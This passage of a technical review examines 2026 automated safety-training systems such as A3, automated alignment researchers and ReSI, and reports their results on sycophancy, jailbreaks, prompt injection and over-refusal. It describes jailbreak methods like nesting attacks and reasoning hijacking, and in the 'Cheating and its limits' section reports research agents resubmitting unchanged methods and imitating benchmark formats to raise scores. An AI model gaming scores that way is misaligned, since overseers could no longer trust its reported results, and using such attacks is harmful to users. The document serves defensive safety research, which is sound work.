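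Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to remove examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. Models trained on the remaining data showed less misalignment on multiple-choice tests than models trained on all of it. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked as well. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations with Petri, misaligned behaviour rose by 0.09 with the forecast-based filter and by 0.13 with no filter, a difference within the margin of error.

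## Fixing one failure from one example: Anthropic's A3

Screening methods remove the parts of a large data set that are likely to do harm, but a developer who has just found a failure in a finished model may have only one recorded example of it and no training data to fix it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system from the Anthropic Fellows Program that starts from that one example. Its AI agents work out what else triggers the failure, write training data and retrain the model repeatedly with different data weights and settings.

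The example can come from an auditing tool such as Petri or from monitoring real conversations. Along with the example, the developer provides a description of the failure and instructions for the judge and for the model that produces the training responses, so a person still decides what counts as good behaviour.

### From one example to about fifty hypotheses

The documentation for the published code, safety-research's *A3*, includes a sample starting point for sycophancy. A user asks what two plus two is, and the model answers four. The user thinks it is five and asks whether the model is sure. The model apologises and agrees that it is five.

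A language model first explains how this exchange might have led to the bad answer. The explanation becomes the first hypothesis, which defines a category of queries that should trigger the same failure. Here the category might be conversations in which a user rejects a correct sum without giving a reason.

An agent then proposes further hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. It can change the topic or the structure of the query. For example, it might move from rejected sums to rejected historical dates, which is one change, and then to users who claim to be history teachers and object several times, which is two more.

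For each hypothesis, Bloom writes 20 harmful queries, and A3 replaces the harmful element in them to produce 20 benign counterparts. What "harmful" means depends on the failure. Zhang, Sleight and Benton tried three:

| Failure | Harmful query | Benign counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user disputes a correct answer | The user corrects a wrong answer |
| Political bias | A political question on which the model should present several views without taking a side | A factual or apolitical question that the model should answer without hedging |
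| Nesting jailbreaks | A harmful request that combines several simple jailbreak techniques | A safe question written in a similar pattern |

The benign queries matter a great deal for sycophancy because a model that learned never to change its answers would pass every harmful query, but it would also keep those answers when they were wrong.

A3 tracks two error rates. The failure rate is the share of harmful queries on which the model behaves badly, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign queries on which it is too defensive. Unlike Data Advisor, A3 gives its agent feedback from the target model. When the agent proposes a new hypothesis, it has both rates for every earlier one, along with sample queries. If the model often fails when users claim to be experts but rarely when they are anonymous, the agent can explore claims of expertise further.

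The agent ran for ten rounds on each failure and produced five or six hypotheses per round. That makes 50 to 60 hypotheses, or about 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries and as many benign ones.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, another Anthropic project from the same month, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) also search for categories instead of single prompts. They look for kinds of user query that make a model violate a written description of its character. They argue that fixed tests miss rare failures, while methods that optimise individual prompts find strings that real users are unlikely to type. A category can be general enough to appear in actual use, and in A3 each category found also yields many training examples.

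### A few dozen weights

Next, an agent sets aside about 10% of the hypotheses as an OOD test set. It might choose the most complicated ones, or those least like the rest. The remaining hypotheses supply both the training data (70% of the total) and the validation data (20%). Validation therefore tests new queries of familiar kinds, and the OOD set tests kinds of query that the model didn't train on.

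A fine-tuning agent then trains the target model with SFT and LoRA. It sets weights for whole hypotheses, not for single examples, so the weighted loss becomes roughly:

$$L(\theta)=(1-\rho)\sum_h w_h\,\bar\ell_h(\theta)+\rho\,\bar\ell_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

Here ℓ̄_h is the average loss on the examples from hypothesis h, the weights w_h add up to one, and ρ is the share of ordinary instruction data. The ordinary prompts come from Dolci, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI. The target model wrote the responses before its safety training, so training on them keeps the model close to its existing behaviour.

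The agent also chooses the learning rate, the number of epochs and the size of the LoRA matrices. Its goal is:

$$\min\ \text{false-positive rate}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{failure rate}<5\%,\quad \text{capability loss}\le 1\%$$

The results of each training run go into a log. The agent reads the whole log, picks new weights and settings, and repeats this for 30 runs.

This is the same kind of nested problem that SEAL solves with a mathematical shortcut. A3 has only a few dozen weights and a small data set, so it can retrain the model and measure how it behaves. It can also aim directly for a low false-positive rate, whereas SEAL's objective reflects that rate only to the extent that its trusted examples do. But 30 runs are too few to explore 50 weights and several other settings systematically, so the result depends heavily on the agent's guesses about what to try next.

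### Results on Qwen

Zhang, Sleight and Benton ran their main tests on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The judge's instructions state whether each query is unsafe and what a good response would do. This makes judging easier, but if A3 has mislabelled a query, the judge will apply the wrong standard to the answer. Mislabelling is a realistic worry because human raters often disagreed with the harmless labels on the similar pairs in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

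For sycophancy, the trained model had a failure rate of 5.3% on the OOD set, narrowly missing the 5% goal, and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But the OOD set covers only a tenth of the hypotheses, or roughly 110 harmful queries, so 5.3% is about six failures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 11%.

A3 can also put 20 chosen examples into the model's prompt instead of changing its weights. This takes much less compute but worked much worse, with 35% failures and 2.3% false positives on the same test.

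Zhang, Sleight and Benton also compared A3 with training on a fixed mixture of 15% ordinary data and 85% queries from A3, drawn at random across hypotheses. They set the harmful share of those queries at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They report that A3 did better than this baseline, and better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extra training. However, the fixed mixture had five attempts with one set of hand-tuned settings, while A3 had 30 attempts and could change the settings as well as the weights, so some of A3's advantage may come from ordinary tuning.

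Tests that other researchers had written give a better idea of how far the training carries over. The ranges are the reported uncertainties.

| Test | Original model | After A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% ± 2.3 | 42.0% ± 2.5 |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% ± 2.5 | 70.4% ± 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, sycophancy model | 52.9% ± 2.5 | 52.4% ± 2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, neutrality model | 52.9% ± 2.5 | 52.4% ± 2.5 |
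| GPQA (science questions), sycophancy model | 31.5% ± 2.3 | 33.5% ± 2.3 |
| GPQA, neutrality model | 31.5% ± 2.3 | 31.2% ± 2.3 |

Both safety gains are about 25 points, far too large to be chance, and A3 produced them from a single starting example of each failure. But the model was still sycophantic in 42% of the cases in the outside test, compared with about 5% on A3's own OOD set. The two tests use different questions and criteria, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the outside test includes forms of sycophancy that A3's hypotheses didn't cover.

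General ability appeared to hold up well, but the uncertainty in the test results is more than twice the one-point loss that A3 allows, so they can't confirm that the model stayed within the limit. Each fix went into a separate copy of the model, but a developer would want all of them in one. The experiments don't test whether a model trained to stand firm on facts would also remain even-handed about politics.

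An older sycophancy collection from Wei and colleagues did worse than A3's data. Fine-tuning Qwen on it raised the failure rate on both the validation and OOD sets and worsened the result on an outside sycophancy test. Zhang, Sleight and Benton conclude that A3's data is more comprehensive and generalises better. That is plausible, but they trained on the older collection with the settings that had worked best for A3's data, and those settings may not have suited the older collection.

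### Keeping only the hardest tenth

A simpler alternative to A3 is to generate many more prompts than needed and train on the ones that draw the worst behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and Benton tested this on nesting jailbreaks. They used Bloom to write ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that drew the most misaligned responses from the target model, rewrote those responses and fine-tuned the model on them.

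The model still failed on 19% of harmful queries in the validation set and 12.7% in the OOD set, with false-positive rates of 8.3% and 0.9%. It missed the 5% goal on both sets, and on validation it did much worse than A3's best runs.

They offer two reasons. A3's generator adapts to what it has found, while Bloom by default does not, and A3 revises the weights to balance failures against false positives. Either could be right, but the experiment can't separate them. A clean test would need all four of these combinations:

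| | Fixed weights | Weights revised by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive prompts from Bloom | Hardest-10% baseline | Not tested |
| A3's adaptive hypotheses | Fixed-mixture baseline | Full A3 |

The bottom row gives some evidence that revising the weights and settings helps. No comparison isolates the effect of the adaptive hypotheses, because the two fixed-weight baselines also differ in how they select prompts and mix in benign data. The experiment also has no comparison with a random tenth of Bloom's prompts, so it doesn't establish that choosing the hardest prompts is worse than choosing at random.

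*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, May 2026) does make that last comparison, in a small experiment. The researchers drew 64 responses from a Llama model to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak attacks and measured how often each attack worked. They set aside attacks that never or always worked, then fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half of the rest or a random half, using safe responses the model itself had given. In some runs they added an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The "refusals" columns give the share of such harmless prompts in WildJailbreak's test set that the model refused.

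| Training data | Llama 3 8B, ASR | Llama 3 8B, refusals | Llama 3.2 3B, ASR | Llama 3.2 3B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

The choice of attacks made little difference when the training data had no harmless prompts, because both models learned to refuse nearly anything that looked like a jailbreak. Once harmless prompts were included, training on the hardest half of the attacks led to fewer successful attacks than training on a random half, but more refusals of harmless prompts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang suggest that the easier attacks in the random half help the model learn to make finer distinctions.

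Hard examples therefore seem to improve safety, as they did in the DataRx experiments, but in the Llama experiment they also increased over-refusal. The problem with A3's baseline was instead that almost a fifth of the attacks in the validation set still succeeded.

Poor coverage is a likely explanation. The worst responses may have come mostly from a few kinds of jailbreak, in which case training on the hardest tenth would teach the model little about the others. Keeping a tenth is also much stricter than keeping half. A3 limits the risk of poor coverage by giving each hypothesis its own weight, so a kind of jailbreak that works only occasionally can still get a share of the training.

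Random variation in the responses may also have contributed. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues ran 50 Bloom scenarios five times each and found that scenarios with mid-range scores varied widely between runs. If a developer tests each prompt once and keeps the worst tenth, some prompts will be selected only because they happened to get an unusually bad response. Averaging over 64 responses largely avoids this, but it requires 64 times as much generation.

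### Forgetting in Llama

A3's results depend heavily on the target model. Zhang, Sleight and Benton repeated the sycophancy experiment on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which lost its general abilities much more easily than Qwen did. When they trained it on the fixed mixture with the settings they had used for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score dropped from 46% to 12%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the model did little better than guessing. Neither LoRA nor the 15% of ordinary data in the mixture prevented the drop.

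The agent avoided the collapse by giving 85% of the training budget to ordinary data and 15% to the sycophancy examples. Safety improved only slightly. The failure rate fell by just over 2 points and the false-positive rate fell by 6 points.

The collapse shows that settings tuned for one model can ruin another. Zhang, Sleight and Benton also take it as evidence that developers need an automated agent to choose the settings, but the experiment doesn't compare the agent with a person or an ordinary automated search over learning rates, either of which might also have found safe settings for Llama. The small safety gain also leaves open whether the 85% share of ordinary data was necessary or just cautious. Later A3-style training in *ReSI* used only 15% to 20% ordinary data on two newer and larger models, though those models may have been less prone to forgetting.

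For practical use, they recommend mixing the safety data into the general post-training data instead of training a finished chat model further. This is sensible because the model would learn safe behaviour alongside everything else, so the safety examples would be less likely to overwrite other skills. However, they didn't test this approach, and it gives up much of A3's convenience. A developer can patch a finished model in a few training runs, but would have to wait for the next full round of post-training to follow this advice. Repeating that round 30 times to find the best weights would usually be impractical, so the developer would have to choose the weights on a smaller scale and hope that they still work in the full run.

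### How independent is the OOD set?

A3's OOD set is a harder test than a random sample of queries, because the agent withholds whole categories and tries to pick unusual ones. But the same system generated the categories, wrote the queries and selected which categories to withhold.

Each hypothesis is at most two changes from an earlier one, so a withheld category may have a parent or a child in the training data. For example, if the model trains on users who claim to be history teachers, a withheld category of users who claim to be chemistry teachers differs only in the subject taught. Withholding a hypothesis and everything derived from it would be a stricter test.

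The same model also writes the queries in all three sets. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues found that the choice of model strongly affects the scenarios Bloom produces. When they generated political scenarios, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral queries, while Grok 4 wrote more queries with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. A target model that trains on one generator's queries could pick up that generator's habits, which would improve its results on every set A3 builds.

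Research on other systems suggests how much this can matter. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from the data sets it had trained on, but 0.912 when the researchers withheld an entire data set. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes a subtler version of the problem in work on Korean dialects. No test item had leaked into training, but scores still rose because the test used the same list of dialect features as the program that had produced the training data. A3's shared family of hypotheses could inflate its scores in a similar way.

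The hardest-10% baseline can be used to check how difficult A3's OOD set is. That model didn't train on A3's hypotheses, so the validation and OOD sets should have been about equally unfamiliar to it. But it did better on the OOD set, by about 6 points on failures and 7 on false positives. With so few queries, the difference in failures could be chance, but the difference in false positives is harder to attribute to chance. For nesting jailbreaks, the categories that the agent set aside as most different therefore seem to have been somewhat easier, so a model could score about as well on this OOD set as on validation without having generalised much.

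The OOD set is also limited by how few categories it contains, only five or six when there are 50 to 60 hypotheses. Writing more queries for each withheld category would give a more precise failure rate on those categories, but would not show how often the model fails on others.

Human review can improve machine-written tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also uses Bloom to generate scenarios, but people checked every machine-written scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behaviour being tested. The test suite also includes scenarios from Petri and others written by hand. Review can remove bad scenarios but can't add missing ones, so the scenarios from other sources probably do more to make the tests independent.

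Training data that closely resembles a test can inflate the score on that test, even when a different system generated it. Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas similar to one of its misalignment tests improved the score on that test but not on separate automated audits. For A3, the best available check against this is the outside tests of sycophancy and neutrality, and both show real gains. The original experiments had no outside test of A3's jailbreak training, but *ReSI* later used A3 as a baseline on four newer models. A3 reduced successful WildJailbreak attacks on all four, although X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks still succeeded for 57% to 96% of harmful requests.

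## Searching over the whole training recipe: automated alignment researchers and ReSI

A3 can change its data, weights and training settings, but it always trains with SFT. Two systems from 2026 also let AI agents choose the training method. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers write entire training programs. ReSI, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, searches combinations of attacks and training methods from a fixed set, then repeats the search on the improved model.

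### How the automated researchers work

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that each try to fix one safety failure in a small model. The revised paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

Before the search begins, four agents survey the published methods. Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel and repeat these steps:

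1. The agent reads the survey and earlier results, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the training code and approves or rejects it.
4. The approved code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can read it.

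The search stops after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores level off.

The monitor rejects any method whose training data comes from the agent or from a larger model. Without this rule, an agent could write good answers and train the target to imitate them, and the result would be weak evidence about the method. The rule also makes the experiment more relevant to the most capable models, which have no stronger model to imitate.

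The monitor also forbids training on benchmark data. The agents can see the names of the three to five benchmarks that determine their score, but not the test questions. One more benchmark is hidden in files that only the scoring program can open.

### Why one neglected benchmark gives a score of zero

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes:

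$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

Here s₀ is the model's score before training, s is its score afterwards and 1 is perfect. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.6 of the gap. The overall score for n benchmarks is the geometric mean:

$$G=(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a method closes 0.6, 0.5 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.37, but their geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 has the same ordinary average and a geometric mean of 0.36. An agent therefore gets no credit for large gains on two benchmarks if it makes no progress on the third.

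The scoring program also disqualifies a method if the model becomes significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

### Results on the ten failures

The agents made progress on every failure. The last column shows the overall score of the best method Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Target model | Gap closed |
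|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
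| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |

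The top-scoring method for each failure also improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark for that failure. These benchmarks differ in how far they test generalisation. The prompt injection benchmark puts the model in a new setting, as an agent using tools, while the power-seeking benchmark consists of more games from a benchmark that the research agents were already optimising.

The researchers then picked one of the leading methods for each failure and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement on the hidden benchmark carried over to the larger models. Because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, Petri's simulated conversations were a more independent test. In those conversations, the chosen methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure and conversation length, on both the small and the larger models.

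Late progress in the search may matter less than the benchmark scores suggest. For two failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri's judge scored behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer:

| Model | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Near the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
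| Winning method | 2.1 | 5.7 |

A middling method achieved nearly all of the improvement. The researchers treat this as an open question because they tested only four methods for each failure.

The winning methods reduced general ability more than their passing results suggest. Instruction following fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. These methods still passed because each ability test had only 200 or 300 questions, too few for Chen, Wen and Kirchner to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

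### Several benchmarks instead of one

The agents' methods generalised because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When the researchers scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two other prompt-injection benchmarks in the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

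The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks on a larger scale, with three teams of eight agents, each assigned a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three refusal tests that the team had not optimised for. The average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

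Optimising one benchmark also rewarded indiscriminate refusal. On StrongREJECT, the methods that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

This is good evidence that a single benchmark is too narrow a target, but it doesn't show how many are enough. Chen, Wen and Kirchner recommend using as many as possible, because transfer from any one benchmark is hard to predict.

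### The comparison with human researchers

The study also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a training method under the same rules. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the research team implemented each one.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents could correct their mistakes dozens of times. The scoring made this disadvantage especially large, since an idea scored zero if any single benchmark didn't improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

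The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Taking the best of a few human ideas also biases the result upwards, but much less.

The agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Averages make the difference look larger. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with 20% for six researchers' proposals.

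The paper acknowledges that this isn't a direct comparison and suggests that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. The agents' model costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea reached final scores similar to those of 30 runs without one. Giving five agents five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the agents soon converged on one family of methods. All the runs began with a survey of human research, so the experiment shows only that one more human idea added little.

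### What data the methods used

The best human and automated methods for reducing deception were very similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly, and both use the model's own answers as the training text.

The human method adapts to the model's failures by testing it on questions with added pressure, such as a false claim of consensus, and mostly keeping those on which it gives in. The automated method instead uses matched pairs. One prompt might contain a document stating that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the other might contain the same document with Canberra. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. If it saw only false statements, it might learn to contradict whatever it read. Pairing harmful requests with benign counterparts prevents over-refusal in the same way.

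That automated method used roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Its questions came from a public instruction collection and short lists of facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols.

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 94% used templates or other data written by a program, 88% used a public data set and 74% used the target model's own responses. About 55% included matched pairs. The median data set size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Among methods targeting the same failure, those with more data generally didn't score higher, except on power seeking.

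Better data alone may not be enough to fix a failure. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the researchers restricted what the agents could change:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT plus self-distillation, on any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities assigned by a teacher, which is a copy of itself. The unrestricted agents improved that teacher by shifting its hidden states away from sycophancy. Each condition had only one run, so the small difference between the first two rows may be noise. The much larger gain from self-distillation suggests that methods such as A3, which adapt only the data and settings for SFT, may miss useful solutions.

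### Cheating and its limits

A monitor that read the agents' records after each run found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. One of the resubmissions reached the top three, but no reported method came from a cheating attempt.

The researchers caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Case studies in Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* also describe agents that sometimes cheat brazenly when told to raise a score. They add that a score can rise while the work misses the point of the task.

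This is a greater danger for research with no reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could convince people that a severely misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents don't deliberately sabotage the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this problem, so their results don't show that agents can handle it.

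### Fixing ten failures together

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the researchers ran two searches, each a week long, in which twelve agents tried to improve a larger model on ten kinds of behaviour at once. They used Petri to score the results.

An ordinary geometric mean would often be zero with ten behaviours, so the researchers modified it:

$$G=\frac{k}{10}\,(c_1c_2\cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

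The product covers only the k behaviours that improved. A method scores 0.05 if it closes half the gap on one behaviour and improves nothing else, and 0.5 if it closes half the gap on all ten.

The ten behaviours conflicted little with one another. On a 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten. The main conflict was between these behaviours and helpfulness. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best accepted submission scored 21.6. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

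*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also describes a test on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the method. It is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so the test is a modest example of a weaker model aligning a stronger one.

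In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 data sets. The best one had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public collections, and closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This result is impressive for so little data, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the full process. Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

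### ReSI's three stages

The automated researchers work against fixed tests, whereas ReSI looks for new attacks each time the model changes. *ReSI*, by Zheng and colleagues (October 2026), gives its research agent much less freedom. The agent, GPT-4o, explains proposals and chooses among preset revisions, while ordinary code runs the training and decides which models to accept. Each round has three stages:

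1. **Attack.** Three automated attackers, including MAGIC's, rewrite harmful requests from WildJailbreak. ReSI keeps the attacks that succeed against the current model.
2. **Pilot runs.** ReSI tries each source of attacks with each available training method, using 512 successful attacks by default. Up to two combinations go forward.
3. **Full training.** ReSI trains on all the successful attacks from the chosen source. If the result falls short, it can add another source, benign counterparts or general data, or reduce the amount of training. It can also follow SFT with RL.

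The best acceptable model becomes the target for the next round.

ReSI can choose from three training methods. A3-style SFT pairs harmful requests with benign counterparts. Critic SFT shows the model one of its own answers and teaches it to reproduce an expert model's critique, followed by a verdict of safe or unsafe. The RL method rewards safe responses to harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones.

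The training data can combine new safety examples, replayed examples from earlier rounds and general instructions:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}+\lambda_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_{\text{general}}=1$$

In DeepSeek's third round, for instance, the shares were 60%, 20% and 20% of 8,400 examples. The balance between harmful and harmless requests also changed, with 1,273 harmless safety examples in each of the first two rounds and 4,339 in the third.

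### The acceptance gate

A new model has to meet three conditions before ReSI accepts it:

$$g>0,\qquad B\ge B_0-\epsilon,\qquad F\ge F_0-\epsilon$$

The safety gain g is the current model's ASR minus the new model's. B is the share of harmless requests that the new model fully answers, and F is its instruction-following score. B₀ and F₀ are the original model's results on the same tests, and the tolerance ε is three percentage points.

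ReSI compares each new model with the original model, which prevents small losses from accumulating. Suppose each round reduces B by two points. Every round would pass if ReSI compared the new model only with the previous one. But the loss relative to the original model is four points after two rounds, so ReSI rejects the second update.

The gate relies on two tests so small that chance could easily decide the outcome of either. ReSI usually measures safety on 128 requests, and stopping a single extra attack counts as a gain. It measures B on 50 harmless requests, where each refusal changes the result by two points, so at most one additional refusal is acceptable.

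One round with a Qwen model shows how the gate guides the search. In a pilot run, critic SFT cut the success rate of H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's written reasoning, to 16%. After full training on four times as many examples, however, the rate was 26%, and instruction following was six points below the original model's. ReSI rejected that model but used it as the starting point for RL. After 20 RL steps, the H-CoT rate was 4% and instruction following was within the limit. After 50 steps, the rate rose to 8%, so ReSI kept the 20-step version.

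### ReSI against A3 and MAGIC

Zheng and colleagues compared ReSI with A3 and MAGIC, some of whose components it reuses. The figures below are percentages. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | H-CoT ASR | X-Teaming ASR | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 11.05 | 72 | 80.50 | 96.0 |
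| | A3 | 4.55 | 40 | 64.15 | 91.6 |
| | MAGIC | 0.40 | 32 | 16.98 | 92.0 |
| | ReSI | 0.45 | 4 | 16.98 | 98.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | None | 85.15 | 98 | 100.00 | 96.0 |
| | A3 | 20.35 | 76 | 95.60 | 90.4 |
| | MAGIC | 8.85 | 60 | 78.62 | 83.6 |
| | ReSI | 2.60 | 18 | 27.67 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 35.15 | 100 | 98.74 | 96.4 |
| | A3 | 1.70 | 20 | 57.23 | 92.4 |
| | MAGIC | 20.70 | 94 | 97.48 | 97.2 |
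| | ReSI | 0.70 | 0 | 37.74 | 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | None | 2.10 | 82 | 64.78 | 88.4 |
| | A3 | 0.70 | 24 | 58.49 | 84.8 |
| | ReSI | 0.35 | 6 | 43.40 | 85.6 |

The X-Teaming results are the strongest evidence that ReSI's training generalises. ReSI didn't train on X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks, but their average success rate still fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. All four ReSI-trained models resisted these attacks better than the commercial and open models in the comparison. The best of those, GPT-5.6-Luna, had an attack success rate of 56.69%.

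ReSI also usually caused less over-refusal than the alternatives. On Qwen, ReSI and MAGIC did equally well against X-Teaming, but the ReSI model answered 98.8% of the harmless questions, compared with 92.0% for MAGIC.

MAGIC barely changed DeepSeek's X-Teaming result, and the model's scores on GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and MMLU-Pro fell by six to seven points. MAGIC worked well on Qwen, so the best training method seems to depend heavily on the target model. ReSI selected A3-style SFT for DeepSeek and a combination of critic SFT and RL for Qwen.

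ReSI preserved general ability fairly well, except on Ministral, which lost 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro. A3 and MAGIC caused similar losses on that model. ReSI's gate measures neither science nor general knowledge, so it could not have prevented those losses.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The H-CoT results are weaker evidence of generalisation than the X-Teaming results. If a model's ASR on WildJailbreak is already below 5%, ReSI uses 50 H-CoT requests to measure its safety gain. Those requests overlap with the final test, as do some of the over-refusal and instruction-following questions. The paper acknowledges that these results are not independent.

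Another limitation is the judge, GPT-4o, which scored responses from 1 to 5 both when ReSI selected attacks and in the final safety tests. An attack counted as successful only if the response scored 5, although a response that contained explicitly prohibited material could score 4. For every method, the true share of unsafe responses may therefore be higher than the table shows.

Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison once and didn't remove parts of ReSI to measure what each part contributes. For Safin-1, ReSI accepted only one round, which used A3-style SFT on WildJailbreak's own prompts. ReSI's advantage over A3 on that model therefore probably comes from the choice of data and settings, or from chance. It can't come from repeated rounds or from the more elaborate attackers.

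### Why the loops stopped

ReSI accepted one round for Safin-1, two each for Qwen and Ministral, and three for DeepSeek. Each search ended when no candidate in the following round passed the gate.

In some cases the tests had probably become too easy. DeepSeek's final H-CoT rate was zero, so if ReSI measured gains on those 50 requests, no further update could have shown one. Qwen had only two H-CoT failures left, and Safin-1 had three. X-Teaming still succeeded against DeepSeek 37.74% of the time, but ReSI didn't use that attack for training or selection.

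The limit on over-refusal may also have contributed. Ministral and Safin-1 both ended up answering 2.8 percentage points fewer harmless questions than before, almost the full three-point allowance. Another round that increased over-refusal even slightly would probably have failed.

When the loop ends, training might therefore still be able to make the model safer. A harder validation test, or one that changed between rounds, might have allowed more progress.

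### Safin-1.5 and removable knowledge

*Safin-1.5* (2026) combines ReSI with a change to the model's structure. Safin-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Its developers moved dangerous biological and cyber knowledge into added experts that they can delete before release. ReSI trains the complete model but tests the version without those experts.

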